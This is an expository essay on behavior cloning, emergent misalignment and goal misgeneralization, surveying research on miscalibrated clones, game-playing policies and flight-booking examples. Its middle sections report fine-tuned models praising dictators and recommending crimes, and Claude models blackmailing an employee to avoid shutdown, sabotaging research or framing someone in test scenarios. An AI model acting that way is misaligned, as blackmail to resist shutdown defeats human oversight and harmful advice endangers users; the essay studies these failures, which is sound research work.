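Leo Gao argues in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, an essay from the time of GPT-3, that cloning can also make a model ask too few questions. People who write demonstrations ask only about things they don't know. If they know more than the model, the model learns to ask as rarely as they do and has to guess at what it doesn't know.

Let z be a fact that the expert knew and x the text that the model sees. The best possible clone gives action a the probability

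p(a | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · p(a | x, z)

Drawing an action from this distribution is the same as guessing z and then acting as if the guess were an observation. Suppose a clerk tells customers which of two warehouses has their parcel. The clerk can look it up, but the customers' messages contain no clue, and each warehouse has half of the parcels. Half of the recorded replies are "north", half are "south", and none are "I don't know". A perfect clone answers in the same proportions, so it is wrong half of the time. Internally, it correctly gives each warehouse a 50% probability, but the customer sees only one confident sentence.

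The guess then becomes part of the text that the model continues, and the model treats it as something a well-informed clerk wrote. The clone of the slot machine player made the same mistake when it treated its own choice of arm as evidence.

Gao also describes the reverse case. A model that has more information than its demonstrator will collect information it doesn't need, then make an equally poor decision without using it. Differences in skill can cause the same problem. If using a calculator carries a small penalty, a model will use it too rarely if it is worse than the demonstrator at mental arithmetic, and too often if it is better. Gao expects the problem to persist even in superhuman models, because the objective rewards seeking information as often as the expert does, rather than as often as is useful for the model.

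The mathematical argument is sound, but the evidence in the essay is weak. The evidence is that GPT-2 and GPT-3 often made up facts, which could have other causes. The argument also depends on a gap between what the demonstrator knows and what the model knows. That gap is much smaller if the model learns from answers it wrote itself, using only information it will also have later.

The clerk's clone gives bad answers to ordinary questions while remaining fluent and doing exactly what the loss rewards, so the fault is in the objective. This failure is neither a shortcut nor a misgeneralized goal, since both involve a rule that works in training but fails elsewhere. The clone has no separate target to return to after a disturbance.

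Light tuning might help, but only if the model learns when to write "I don't know", not just to write it more often. Gao expects reinforcement learning to encourage this, since an overconfident agent earns less reward, but a flawed reward causes other problems. The essay suggests a penalty that is small for corrections of confidence and large for all other changes to the model. The usual penalty for moving away from the original model doesn't distinguish between them.

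### From insecure code to praise for dictators

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw the user hadn't asked for. The training was plain behavioral cloning. Afterward, the model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that in the original experiment, the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions that Betley's team had fixed in advance.

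According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), control models fine-tuned on secure code didn't show the effect, and neither did those fine-tuned on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. Fine-tuning on insecure code was therefore not enough by itself to produce the effect.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on incorrect car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for ways to make money quickly by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Correct advice in the same fields did not have this effect. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, and in one field, health, a dataset that was only 25% incorrect caused mild misalignment. The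 effect also appeared when the team used reinforcement learning to reward bad answers, so it is not specific to cloning.

### Why a narrow lesson spreads

The leading explanation is that the model learns something about the character whose words it is predicting. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose asking, for each training example, what sort of character would give that answer to that request. Training on the example then makes the assistant more like that character.

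As a rough illustration, suppose a malicious programmer is at first 99 times less likely than an honest one. The malicious programmer puts flaws in half of their programs, and the honest one does so by accident in 5%. Each flawed program multiplies the odds of malice by 0.5/0.05 = 10, so after two flawed programs the two programmers are about equally likely. But if the user has asked for flawed code, both programmers would supply it, so the example is no evidence of malice, which explains the result of the educational control.

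Taken literally, the calculation would make malice practically certain after 6,000 examples, but most of the model's answers to unrelated questions were not misaligned.

Evidence from inside the networks supports the idea of a character. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find features that became more active after the harmful fine-tuning. The most influential one activates on toxic speech by morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in four open-weight models. The team also searched a million web documents for text connected with such features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

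Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf identified a small set of directions in the activity of a 14-billion-parameter model that separate reckless speakers from cautious ones. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions made almost no difference. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was supposed to learn. The intervention may therefore have prevented it from learning to play a bad adviser at all, leaving no narrow behavior to generalize.

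Nadaf also repeated the educational control, but it did not lower the rate of misaligned answers. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0% for those trained on the educational version. The rates are low and come from a much smaller model than GPT-4o, but the result is the opposite of what the character-based account predicts.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) offer a less human-like explanation, in which bad behavior spreads to prompts that resemble the training data. Before any harmful fine-tuning, they measured how far the network's activity on each of 822 prompts from real chats was from its average activity on the training prompts. Prompts at smaller distances got more harmful answers after the fine-tuning. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over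 12 combinations of model and dataset. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

The correlation uses averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so it overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt. Still, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that a network's activity before fine-tuning predicts which questions will get misaligned answers afterwards.

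Li and colleagues consider their results incompatible with a general evil character. When they told the original models to be evil, distance from the training data didn't consistently predict how harmful the answers were. However, the correlation ranged from −0.66 to +0.69 across the four prompted models, and in one of them it was as strong as after fine-tuning. A learned character might also emerge more readily in situations like those where the model learned it. The two explanations therefore fit together fairly well. The character explains why unrelated topics are affected and why the framing of the code can matter, while distance explains why some questions are affected more than others.

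Training may favor the broad lesson because, according to a separate 2026 finding summarized in *Follow the Gradient*, a general tendency toward misalignment achieves lower loss on the narrow training data and is more stable than a change limited to the task. However, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) calls the cause contested and cites evidence that the measured rates change substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold.

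### A character trait rather than a goal

Coherent changes in behavior across unrelated topics look more like a goal than a typical shortcut does. The rule "be harmful" would lead us to expect advice to rob a bank, but "leave user input unchecked in Python code" wouldn't. Attributing a single goal to the model predicts its behavior in new situations, as attributing "run right" did in CoinRun. Unlike a ruler detector, the model also doesn't depend on one incidental feature of its input.

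But "malicious" or "reckless" describes the model's harmful answers better than any particular goal does. Praising a dictator, suggesting a bank robbery and giving dangerous health advice are similar in tone, but they don't work toward a common result. Wang and colleagues also found that different training data led to different kinds of misbehavior. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice.

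The models remain competent, since the usual measurement excludes incoherent answers. But a model that gives harmful answers 6% or 20% of the time is far from optimal at being harmful, so it doesn't meet Shah and colleagues' criterion of a near-optimal score on another task.

Li and colleagues happen to have run something like a disturbance test. They added random tokens to the end of the eight standard questions, which left the meaning essentially unchanged. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average harmfulness of answers to the same question varied by 51 to 74 points, depending on the model. A meaningless suffix should not so easily divert a system that is pursuing harm.

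Misaligned models evidently retain the ability to behave well. After Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of its answers were still misaligned. With the same amount of correct health advice, the figure was 0.5%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similarly quick recovery that was largely a side effect of differences in the length of the training answers. When the researchers removed these differences, models could go back and forth between misaligned and aligned behavior repeatedly. This doesn't refute Wang and colleagues' result, but it makes the speed of recovery weaker evidence that misaligned models retain this ability.

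Emergent misalignment is therefore not a standard shortcut, and on this evidence it isn't a misgeneralized goal either. The training examples did not determine how broadly the behavior should apply, and the model learned a disposition broader than the task. Marks and colleagues think it makes sense to attribute goals to the character a model plays, but they leave open whether the network has any agency beyond that character.

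### Teaching reasons as well as actions

If training on a few thousand bad examples can make a model behave badly beyond those examples, good examples might improve its behavior in the same way. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Teaching Claude Why* at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They started from a known failure in a fictional scenario where Claude works as an agent with access to a company's email. It learns that an employee named Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models used the affair to blackmail him.

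The researchers used three kinds of training, but only supervised fine-tuning on chat transcripts is behavioral cloning in the sense used here, because the model learns to reproduce an assistant's replies. Claude itself usually wrote those replies, with extra instructions or with a filter that removed bad ones. Training on synthetic documents, such as stories about well-behaved AI systems, uses the same next-token loss, but the model imitates an author rather than an assistant. The third kind, reinforcement learning, is not imitation.

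The table shows results for supervised fine-tuning of Claude Sonnet 4. The rate is the average across three tests that tempt the model to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Training transcripts | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Claude declines similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar temptations, with more ethical reasoning in the replies | about 29 million | about 3% |
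| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Claude advises users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The second row is surprising because training a model to copy its roughly 10,000 transcripts barely helped, even though all of them show the assistant declining a temptation much like those in the test. For the third row, the researchers gave Claude extra instructions while it wrote the replies, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to respect established rules. They removed these instructions before training. In the replies, the assistant still declined the temptation but more often explained why.

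Training on cases like the test didn't improve results on a separate automated audit, which covers a wider range of misbehavior. The model trained on advice transcripts had the best overall result in that audit. In those transcripts, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only talks about what to do, so they resemble the test much less.

The content of the replies and the choice of situations both seem to have mattered. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each reply to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the misalignment rate on the test was 19%, slightly worse than after training on plain refusals, so advice alone did little to lower it. The larger set of test-like cases also contained ethical reasoning and brought the rate down to about 1%, but it didn't improve the audit results. Including the reasoning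 made imitation more effective, and the effect generalized better when the examples weren't all built like the test.

A behavioral clone learns to predict written reasons like any other tokens. Including reasons may help because a bare refusal fits many rules, such as "decline this kind of offer", while an explanation includes considerations that should also decide other cases. In terms of causal confusion, the explanation puts the cause of the decision into the data. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

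Training a different experimental model on many texts about the constitution, especially stories about admirable AI systems, also reduced its blackmail rate, from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail. In tests on smaller models, the benefits of document training lasted through later reinforcement learning. All of these results come from one company's models and tests, and mostly from models that were no longer its newest.

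The original blackmail looks more goal-directed than anything else in this section, since it took skill and wasn't a habitual movement. Models that chose it often reasoned that a shutdown would prevent them from achieving a goal in their instructions, such as serving American interests, then decided to use the affair as leverage.

However, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more in the scenario about sabotaging research when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which should be irrelevant to such a goal. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model treats the scenario as the beginning of a dramatic story and continues it as an AI in fiction would. If so, a cue selects the character, which then pursues a goal competently, much as the sight of a familiar object selected the target for some robot arms. Cloning alone can't explain the failure, because Claude 4 had also gone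 through reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute it mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats and didn't cover agents with tools.

Fine-tuning on 3 million tokens of advice data, a tiny amount compared with pretraining, was enough to change the model's behavior. The model could already work out the acceptable response before this training. After fine-tuning, it considered blackmail, rejected it and accepted the shutdown as a legitimate decision.

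The model trained on test-like cases has a different fault. It has learned to decline temptations that resemble its examples, but this doesn't reliably extend to other situations. It has learned a shortcut rather than a rival goal, because declining those temptations is part of the intended task. The test score corresponds to held-out error. Anthropic had used this kind of data to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such cases.

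## Game-playing policies trained with more data and larger networks

Spencer and colleagues attributed the brake-light failure to limited data or a limited network. If they are right, the failure should diminish with more data and larger networks. Video games are convenient for testing this because people play them for thousands of hours and a computer can record every key press. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) collected more than 8,300 hours of play by experienced players in over 40 games, including Doom, Quake and Fortnite, and trained a policy called P2P to imitate them.

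P2P receives a small image of the screen 20 times a second and outputs key presses and mouse movements. It also receives earlier actions, which are the human player's during training and its own during play. This makes the copycat problem more likely, especially at a high frame rate. If a player changes keys about once a second, repeating the last action is right on roughly 95% of steps at 20 frames per second but only 80% at 5.

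Yue and colleagues kept past actions as an input because this made the policy hold keys down for several frames before switching, as people do. They saw pronounced copying of past actions when they had little training data, and also when the main network predicted the key presses directly instead of leaving that step to a small second network.

### A toy brake light

The team first built a toy version of the brake-light problem. At each step, a network sees whether there is an obstacle, whether the brake light is on from the previous step, and three random numbers. It learns from a driver who brakes exactly when there is an obstacle. Obstacles last for several steps, so the light usually agrees with the braking. To find out which cue a network had learned, the team calculated

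c = log p(brake | obstacle, light off) − log p(brake | no obstacle, light on)

A network that brakes with probability 0.99 in the first situation and 0.01 in the second has a c of log 99, or about 4.6. A network that follows the light might have a c of −4.6. For a perfect network, c is infinite.

All the nonlinear networks came close to the right rule, and deeper ones did so faster. A linear network made no progress, although a linear rule solves the task perfectly. This is puzzling because a linear network trained with the log loss can't get stuck on a wrong rule and should eventually reach the right one. The experiment therefore seems to measure how fast networks learn the right rule rather than whether they can learn it.

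The toy recordings also contain the steps that distinguish the two rules, where an obstacle has just appeared or gone away.

### Measuring reliance on the screen

For the main experiment, the team used about 7,000 hours of play, or 500 million frames. They trained networks with 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.2 billion parameters on 6%, 12.5%, 25%, 50% and 100% of that data.

Predictions improved smoothly with more data. For the largest network, the loss on held-out play closely followed

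L(D) = 1.111 + (17/D)^0.2336

where D is the number of training frames and a loss of 1 would mean perfect prediction of the keys. By this formula, going from 30 million to 500 million frames lowers the loss from about 1.146 to 1.129. That corresponds to raising the typical probability of the player's actual keys from 87% to 89%. Such a small change gives no hint of which cue the network uses.

Nobody can list the right causes of every key press in Fortnite, so Yue and colleagues measured something narrower, namely how much the policy's predictions depend on the screen rather than on past actions. They took recorded sequences and replaced random frames with frames from other scenes of the same game, while leaving the action history alone. The score adds up how much the predictions changed:

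score = Σ KL( f(o, a), f(õ, a) )

Here o is the original series of frames, õ the altered one, a the action history and f the policy's predicted probabilities. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. A policy that only copied its last action would score zero. For a single key, changing the probability from 90% to 85% gives a divergence of about 0.011.

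The score generally rose with network size and the amount of data, except on the smallest dataset, which had 30 million frames. Yue and colleagues conclude that scaling up both may be one practical solution to causal confusion.

They also see a parallel with the toy experiment, where depth helped. But their large networks do not get steadily deeper as they get bigger, so a trend with size is not necessarily a trend with depth. From smallest to largest, the networks have 10, 20, 9 and 22 layers. The 600-million-parameter network is shallower than the smallest one, though twice as wide.

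### What a higher score leaves open

The score shows how strongly the screen influences the policy, but not whether the policy uses the right part of the screen. A clone that brakes when a dashboard light comes on would score well because the light is in the picture, and the Pong clone that came to depend on the game score shown on screen would too.

A network that has memorized its training frames may also react strongly to swapped frames. The score kept rising after networks had begun to overfit, and at some points in training, the 600-million-parameter network scored higher when trained on 30 million frames than on 500 million. The reported trend uses each network's results at its lowest test loss, which is sensible, but Yue and colleagues acknowledge that reliance on the screen and good generalization don't always go together.

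Results from actual play are more informative, and they are mixed. The table shows averages over three runs in two simple games the team built. The last column counts how often the policy stood idle, much as the stalled cars did, based on the evaluators' notes on 18 runs per network in Doom and Quake.

| Parameters | Hovercraft, seconds per lap | Shooting game, hits made minus hits taken | Idle spells in Doom and Quake |
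|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 42 | 24 | 2 |
| 300 million | 37 | 21 | 8 |
| 600 million | 44 | 28 | 2 |
| 1.2 billion | 37 | 37 | 1 |

The largest network did best or tied for best on every measure. The evaluators, who had worked on the paper but didn't know which network they were watching, also preferred its play. But results did not improve steadily across the four sizes, and the idle counts are too small to show a trend. Better play could also come from better vision rather than less copying.

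A further experiment shows that better prediction doesn't guarantee better play. The team first trained a 600-million-parameter network on about ten times as much unlabeled video, using another network's guesses at the players' actions as labels, and then trained it on the human recordings. Its test loss was much lower than that of the ordinary network of the same size, but evaluators did not significantly prefer its play.

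Some of the gap between prediction and play arose because the team's code shrank images slightly differently in training and in play. The results looked the same to a person, but the difference affected the policy.

P2P had human corrections as well as scale to protect it against copying. While a trained policy played, a person watched, took over when it got stuck, and then handed back control. These corrections make up less than 1% of the data, but *Cortex* (2026), a paper about a compact Quake-playing clone, describes them as directly relevant to P2P's ability to recover. When the person takes over, the history still shows the policy's bad actions, and the right next action is usually different. Even a few such examples could discourage copying more than many hours of ordinary play.

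### Shorts, sun and ice cream

There is also a theoretical argument that some causal confusion survives any amount of static data, meaning data that somebody recorded without the learner taking part. Suppose a person tends to wear shorts and buy ice cream when the sun shines, and a model sees records of the clothes and the purchases but not of the weather. When the person wears shorts, they buy ice cream on 90% of sunny days and 25% of other days. The right prediction from shorts alone is then

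p(ice cream | shorts) = 0.9·s + 0.25·(1 − s)

where s is the share of shorts days that are sunny. If s is 0.8 in one town and 0.2 in another, the right predictions are 77% and 38%. A model trained on equally many shorts days from both towns will predict 57.5%, which is wrong in both. More records from the same two towns only make it more certain of 57.5%. If the records named the town, the model could learn the right figure for each.

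But even then, it could not reliably predict what happens if somebody hands out shorts. Suppose half of all days are sunny, the person wears shorts on 90% of sunny days and 10% of other days, and clothes have no effect on the purchases. The records will show ice cream on 83.5% of days with shorts and 31.5% of days without. A shop that hands out shorts to sell more ice cream would expect a large increase and get none, because the true rate is 57.5% either way. The same records would fit a world in which shorts make people want ice cream, so collecting more of them would not reveal the shop's mistake.

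*Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress* applies this reasoning to language models. These models learn to predict a static dataset, but to interact with people they need to predict the consequences of their own actions, p(X | do(A)). The post tentatively suggests that AI companies have been scaling the wrong kind of prediction.

In cloning terms, buying ice cream is the expert's action and wearing shorts is the cue. A clone that buys ice cream whenever it wears shorts does fairly well as long as somebody else picks its clothes to suit the weather. If it instead wears whatever it wore yesterday, the shorts no longer indicate whether it is sunny.

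### Would a better model drop the false cause?

One reply is that larger models compress their data better. As compression improves, fewer rules can achieve it. The true causal structure is always among those rules, so better compression should eventually eliminate shallow patterns such as the link between shorts and ice cream.

This is plausible if the data contain other traces of the weather, such as dates or sunscreen sales. A large network could infer from these whether it was sunny, and the shorts would then add little information. Without such traces, the shorts are evidence about the weather, and a model that ignored them would predict worse, so the best compressor would keep the correlation. Gregor Mendel did infer hereditary factors he could not see, but he did it through experiments, crossing pea plants, rather than from a static record.

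Language models can also learn about causes from text, because people write about causes and the results of experiments. A model can learn this way that wearing shorts doesn't make people buy ice cream, just as most people learn most of their science from books. Skeptics accept that models may learn to discuss causes correctly but doubt that this knowledge will reliably guide their other predictions. The argument also hardly applies to P2P, which learned from screens, actions and short instructions.

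Others accept that the confusion may persist but see it as a capability problem rather than an alignment problem. The shop in the example has the goal its owner intended but is wrong about how to achieve it. Developers have strong commercial reasons to fix such errors, and a system that kept making them would hardly count as superintelligent.

This seems right about the shop, but it is less reassuring if the confusion affects what a system pursues. A system that learned to collect shorts, because shorts accompanied ice cream in training, could be very good at it. It might also become powerful in many other ways before anybody corrected the mistake.

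### A shortcut that more data can't remove

Guo and colleagues make a different argument against relying on more data. They train a small correcting network to predict h − b, where h is the operator's action and b is the action the large model proposed. They point out that b is part of this label, whereas in the classic cases of causal confusion the cue only happens to predict the label.

Suppose the small network g receives b as well as x, the camera images and the robot's state. Its error is then

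g(b, x) − (h − b) = (b + g(b, x)) − h

The right-hand side is the error of a policy that outputs b + g(b, x) and imitates the operator directly. Every correcting network therefore corresponds to exactly one clone of the operator with the same loss, whatever the data and the loss function. If the large model outputs a movement of 10 mm and the operator moves 7 mm, the small network can arrive at −3 either by learning to subtract 3 or by predicting the 7 itself and subtracting the 10.

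No dataset can favor a perfect correction over a perfect replacement, but this result is limited because both lead to the same action, unlike the brake-light rule and the hazard rule, which lead to different actions on the road. In many of the failed trials, the gripper hovered above the target and moved slightly back and forth until time ran out. The harm comes from training a small network on too few takeovers, so a larger network and many more takeovers should reduce it, even though the equation stays the same.

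Guo and colleagues found a less demanding remedy: giving the small network only the size of the proposed movement. On a real robot inserting plugs into sockets, two hours of human corrections then raised the success rate from 10% to 53.3%. Retraining the large model on two hours of corrections raised it only to 20%. Each rate is based on 30 trials.

### When more data helps

The earlier small brake-light model, in which the situation changes on one step in a thousand, shows how these claims fit together. The table compares a policy that follows the light with one that follows the hazard.

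| What the recordings show | Held-out error, light rule | Held-out error, hazard rule | Long-run mistakes if the light rule drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hazard, including when it appears and goes away | 0.1% | 0% | 50% |
| The hazard, but only while it agrees with the light | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| No hazard, only the light | 0.1% | Not available | 50% |

If the recordings show hazards appearing and going away, the cue can be separated from the cause, and scale helps in two ways. More data helps because the chance that a recording contains no step on which the rules disagree falls from 37% for 1,000 steps to below 0.01% for 10,000. A larger network helps by coming closer to the perfect vision that the 0% in the table assumes. The network that recognized hazards 99% of the time predicted the recordings better by following the light, but one that recognizes them 99.95% of the time does better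 by following the hazard. The cue can be separated from the cause in the toy experiment by Yue and colleagues, and probably in much of their game data too, since players often change what they are doing and the reason is usually visible on the screen.

If the hazard and the light agree in every recorded frame, a rule based on either one fits the data equally well. More recordings of the same kind won't change that, so the network's design and training determine which rule it learns. A larger network could favor either one. Different data would help, as more varied viewpoints did for the robot arms, and so would a few labels for situations in which the light and the hazard disagree.

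When the camera doesn't capture the hazard, more data makes the clone rely more on the light, which is the best predictor it has. On the road, the light only repeats the clone's last action, so no policy with these inputs can do better than chance. The cause is also unobserved in the shorts example, but if the recordings contain enough traces of it, a large network can infer it, and scale may help. The compression argument works only when the recordings contain enough of these traces.

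### What this implies about wrong goals

A failure that disappears with better data may still have been caused by a wrong goal. In CoinRun's original training levels, the coin was always at the end of the level, so an agent that went to the end also reached the coin. Moving the coin in a few levels separated the two goals and led to improvement, but that doesn't change what the original agent had learned.

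Training does the least to rule out a wrong goal when a cue is perfectly redundant, because the policy can learn every skill the task requires without anything in its training determining what those skills are for. If the policy settles on an unintended target, a larger network may pursue that target more skilfully. But redundancy alone doesn't give a policy a wrong goal, since a clone that follows a redundant brake light still has no target outside itself.

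If a cause is unobserved, the failure would be one of capability, because the policy lacks information that the intended task requires and light tuning can't supply it.

When the cue is separable and the failure fades with ordinary scaling, the training data already favored the intended behavior, and the failure looks like an estimation error. The copying that Yue and colleagues tried to measure seems to be such an error. Even where the copying persists, holding down the same key is too trivial to count as a goal.

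Another of their tests comes closer to showing a wrong goal. In a Quake maze, the player must press three red buttons to open a door, and without instructions P2P consistently failed to press all three. Yue and colleagues explain that skipping a button is only a subtle departure from what the players did, so imitation does little to prevent it. Adding the instruction "press the red button" substantially raised the success rate. Since changing the prompt counts as light tuning, P2P evidently had much of the necessary skill. The test doesn't establish whether P2P was doing some other task well when it skipped buttons, such as following the players' usual route through the maze.

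## Which of these failures count as wrong goals

Only some failures of cloned policies resemble the pursuit of a wrong goal. The table applies the four questions from the first section to each case, then the two definitions of goal misgeneralization. The "Agent or device" column follows Langosco and colleagues, who compare how well a goal and a fixed rule explain the behavior. Nobody has run the agents-and-devices calculation on any of these trained networks, so the entries in that column are judgments. The last column follows Shah and colleagues, who require that the system be capable of the intended task but do another task instead.

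| Case | Competence survives | Does a non-trivial task well | Returns to its target when disturbed | Light tuning would be enough | Agent or device | Capable, but pursuing another goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun agent (reinforcement learning) | Yes | Yes, reaching the right-hand end | Probably | Not tested | Probably agent | Yes |
| Ruler classifier | Unclear | No | Not applicable | Not tested | Tie | Doubtful |
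| Brake-light clone | Unclear | No | No | Unclear | Device | No |
| Stalled car | Yes, unless its vision is at fault | No | Probably not | Unclear | Device | No |
| Car that steers at route markers | Yes | Yes, reaching the markers | Yes | Not tested | Tie | Unproven |
| Robot arm that takes the wrong object | Yes | Often, the familiar task | In some real-arm trials | Mostly | Undecided | Defensible for some trials |
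| Gopher asking "What's 6?" | Yes | Barely | No way to test | Probably | Tie | Arguably |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code | Yes | No | No | Probably | Neither fits well | No |
| P2P skipping a button in Quake | Yes | Unknown | Not tested | Largely | Undecided | Possible |

The blackmail by Claude models is missing because reinforcement learning had shaped those models as well as imitation. Several of the cells are open to dispute:

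- The CoinRun agent is "probably" an agent because "run right and jump when something is in the way" is also a short rule. Its last cell is "yes" because Shah and colleagues count it, although nobody has tuned a finished agent to fetch the coin.
- Shah and colleagues also count the ruler classifier, but they report no tuning test for it and only a tendency to follow the ruler.
- The stalled car drove well until it stopped, which is why its competence survives. It still fails the last column, because standing in the road accomplishes nothing difficult.
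- For the route markers, "turn toward the next marker" is about as simple as "reach the next marker". A detour would separate the two, but nobody has tried one.
- The verdict on the robot arm rests mainly on real-arm trials in which the objects' positions varied, and there were only ten of these per instruction.
- The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave harmful answers to at most a fifth of the questions. A character trait describes those answers better than either a goal or a rule.
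- P2P could press the buttons when told to, but nobody has checked whether it was doing some other task well when it skipped one.

The "What's 6?" case is hard to settle because observers are unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) contrasts this with animals, whose drives, such as feeding or fleeing, observers can usually guess and whose beliefs they can infer from behavior. Gopher's question is equally consistent with a model that aims to ask something before it answers and one that aims to evaluate the expression but treats the 6 as an unknown.

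It is also unclear how well a policy must do the other task for its failure to count as goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues ask for a near-optimal score, but one of their own agents divided its effort between two goals. It collected apples in a grid world and picked up shields against monsters. They trained it on 25-step episodes, when monsters were nearly always around, and tested it on 200-step episodes. Once the monsters were gone, it kept collecting shields it no longer needed, but it still collected some apples. If this counts as goal misgeneralization, a robot arm that completes the familiar task in 60.9% of attempts might count too.

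Researchers could fill in more of the table by measuring each policy's return on both the true goal and the proxy goal, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did for their maze agents. They never trained the agents on the proxy's reward, and they checked that the agents performed well on levels where the two goals agree. The agents that did badly on the true goal did well on the proxy, so incompetence was not the main explanation for their failures. Fang and colleagues' counts of named and familiar tasks serve the same purpose for robot arms.

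### Can supervised training produce a goal?

One could argue that a clone can't have a wrong goal because its training contains no goal. The loss compares each action with the expert's and doesn't measure what the action leads to. One consequence, described in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), is that regularization can help a clone handle unfamiliar inputs but can't train it to steer back to situations the demonstrator would normally be in. Methods that score the policy while it acts can do this. Returning to a target is one of the clearest signs of a goal, and cloning doesn't reward it.

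A policy can learn a behavior that its training didn't specifically reward. For example, the cars with route markers returned to their lanes from positions that nobody had demonstrated.

Shah and colleagues give an example that doesn't even need a neural network. Alice teaches an assistant to book flights by showing it which flights she has chosen in the past. The assistant gives each available flight the score

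θ₁ · cost + θ₂ · stops + θ₃ · night

and books the flight with the highest score. Here "night" is 1 if any part of the trip is at night and 0 otherwise. To learn, the assistant searches for weights θ that reproduce Alice's choices, and its training score is simply the share of choices it gets right. This is supervised learning with a loss of 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch.

Alice's weights are [−1, −5, −3], so she dislikes high prices, stops and night flights. The assistant happens to find [1, −5, 2]. The table gives the flights from the two training examples, followed by an invented list that shows how the two sets of weights can give different flights the highest score. Bold type marks the highest score in each list.

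| List | Cost | Stops | Night | Score, Alice's weights | Score, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 7 | 0 | Yes | **−10** | **9** |
| Training 1 | 4 | 1 | Yes | −12 | 1 |
| Training 1 | 8 | 1 | No | −13 | 3 |
| Training 2 | 8 | 0 | Yes | **−11** | **10** |
| Training 2 | 5 | 1 | Yes | −13 | 2 |
| Training 2 | 7 | 1 | No | −12 | 2 |
| New | 3 | 0 | No | **−3** | 3 |
| New | 6 | 0 | No | −6 | 6 |
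| New | 9 | 0 | Yes | −12 | **11** |

Both sets of weights reproduce both of Alice's choices. On the new list, Alice would take the cheapest flight, but the assistant would book the flight she likes least, an expensive night flight. In Shah and colleagues' test, the assistant also booked the worst flight available.

Alice's two choices narrow down her preferences surprisingly little. They require only that

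θ₂ ≤ 3θ₁ and θ₂ ≤ θ₃ − |θ₁|

For Alice's weights, these conditions become −5 ≤ −3 and −5 ≤ −4. For the learned weights, they become −5 ≤ 3 and −5 ≤ 1. Even the weights [1, 1, 4] meet both conditions, although an assistant with those weights would prefer flights with more stops.

A lookup rule could also fit the same choices perfectly. It might store the two training lists with Alice's choice for each, and take the first flight on any other list. Reordering the flights on the new list would change its booking, while the assistant with the learned weights would book the same flight in any order. We can also use the assistant's weights to predict how it makes trade-offs. Among nonstop flights, it should prefer a night flight costing 5 to a day flight costing 6 (7 points to 6), but not to a day flight costing 8.

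Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the two systems fail in different ways. Changing three numbers would make the assistant serve Alice, so it has the capability but has misgeneralized the goal. The lookup rule would need a new entry for every new list, which is no quicker than starting from scratch, so it has a capability failure. Both systems learned from the same examples with the same loss, so the loss can't determine whether a system has a goal.

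The example is less convincing as a model of ordinary cloning, because its designers built in the step that maximizes a score and training supplied only the weights. A network that turns camera images into steering angles has no such step unless it develops one. The agents-and-devices comparison might not detect the assistant's goal, since "book the flight with the highest cost + 2 · night − 5 · stops" works equally well as a rule. The example shows that supervised training doesn't rule out goals, but not that neural networks commonly acquire them this way.

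AlphaGo's policy network comes closer to showing this. Orseau and colleagues found it easier to describe by a goal than by its mechanism. The network first learned to predict human players' moves, and *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) lists Go programs among the applications of imitation learning. But it then improved by playing against itself, so it wasn't trained purely by behavioral cloning either.

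### A perfect clone of the coin-ignoring agent

Suppose engineers train a clone on recordings of the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin. If the clone presses each button with the same probability as the original on every possible screen, the two will produce the same distribution of rollouts in every level, wherever the coin is. Nobody could then tell by watching them play which one learned from rewards and which learned from labels.

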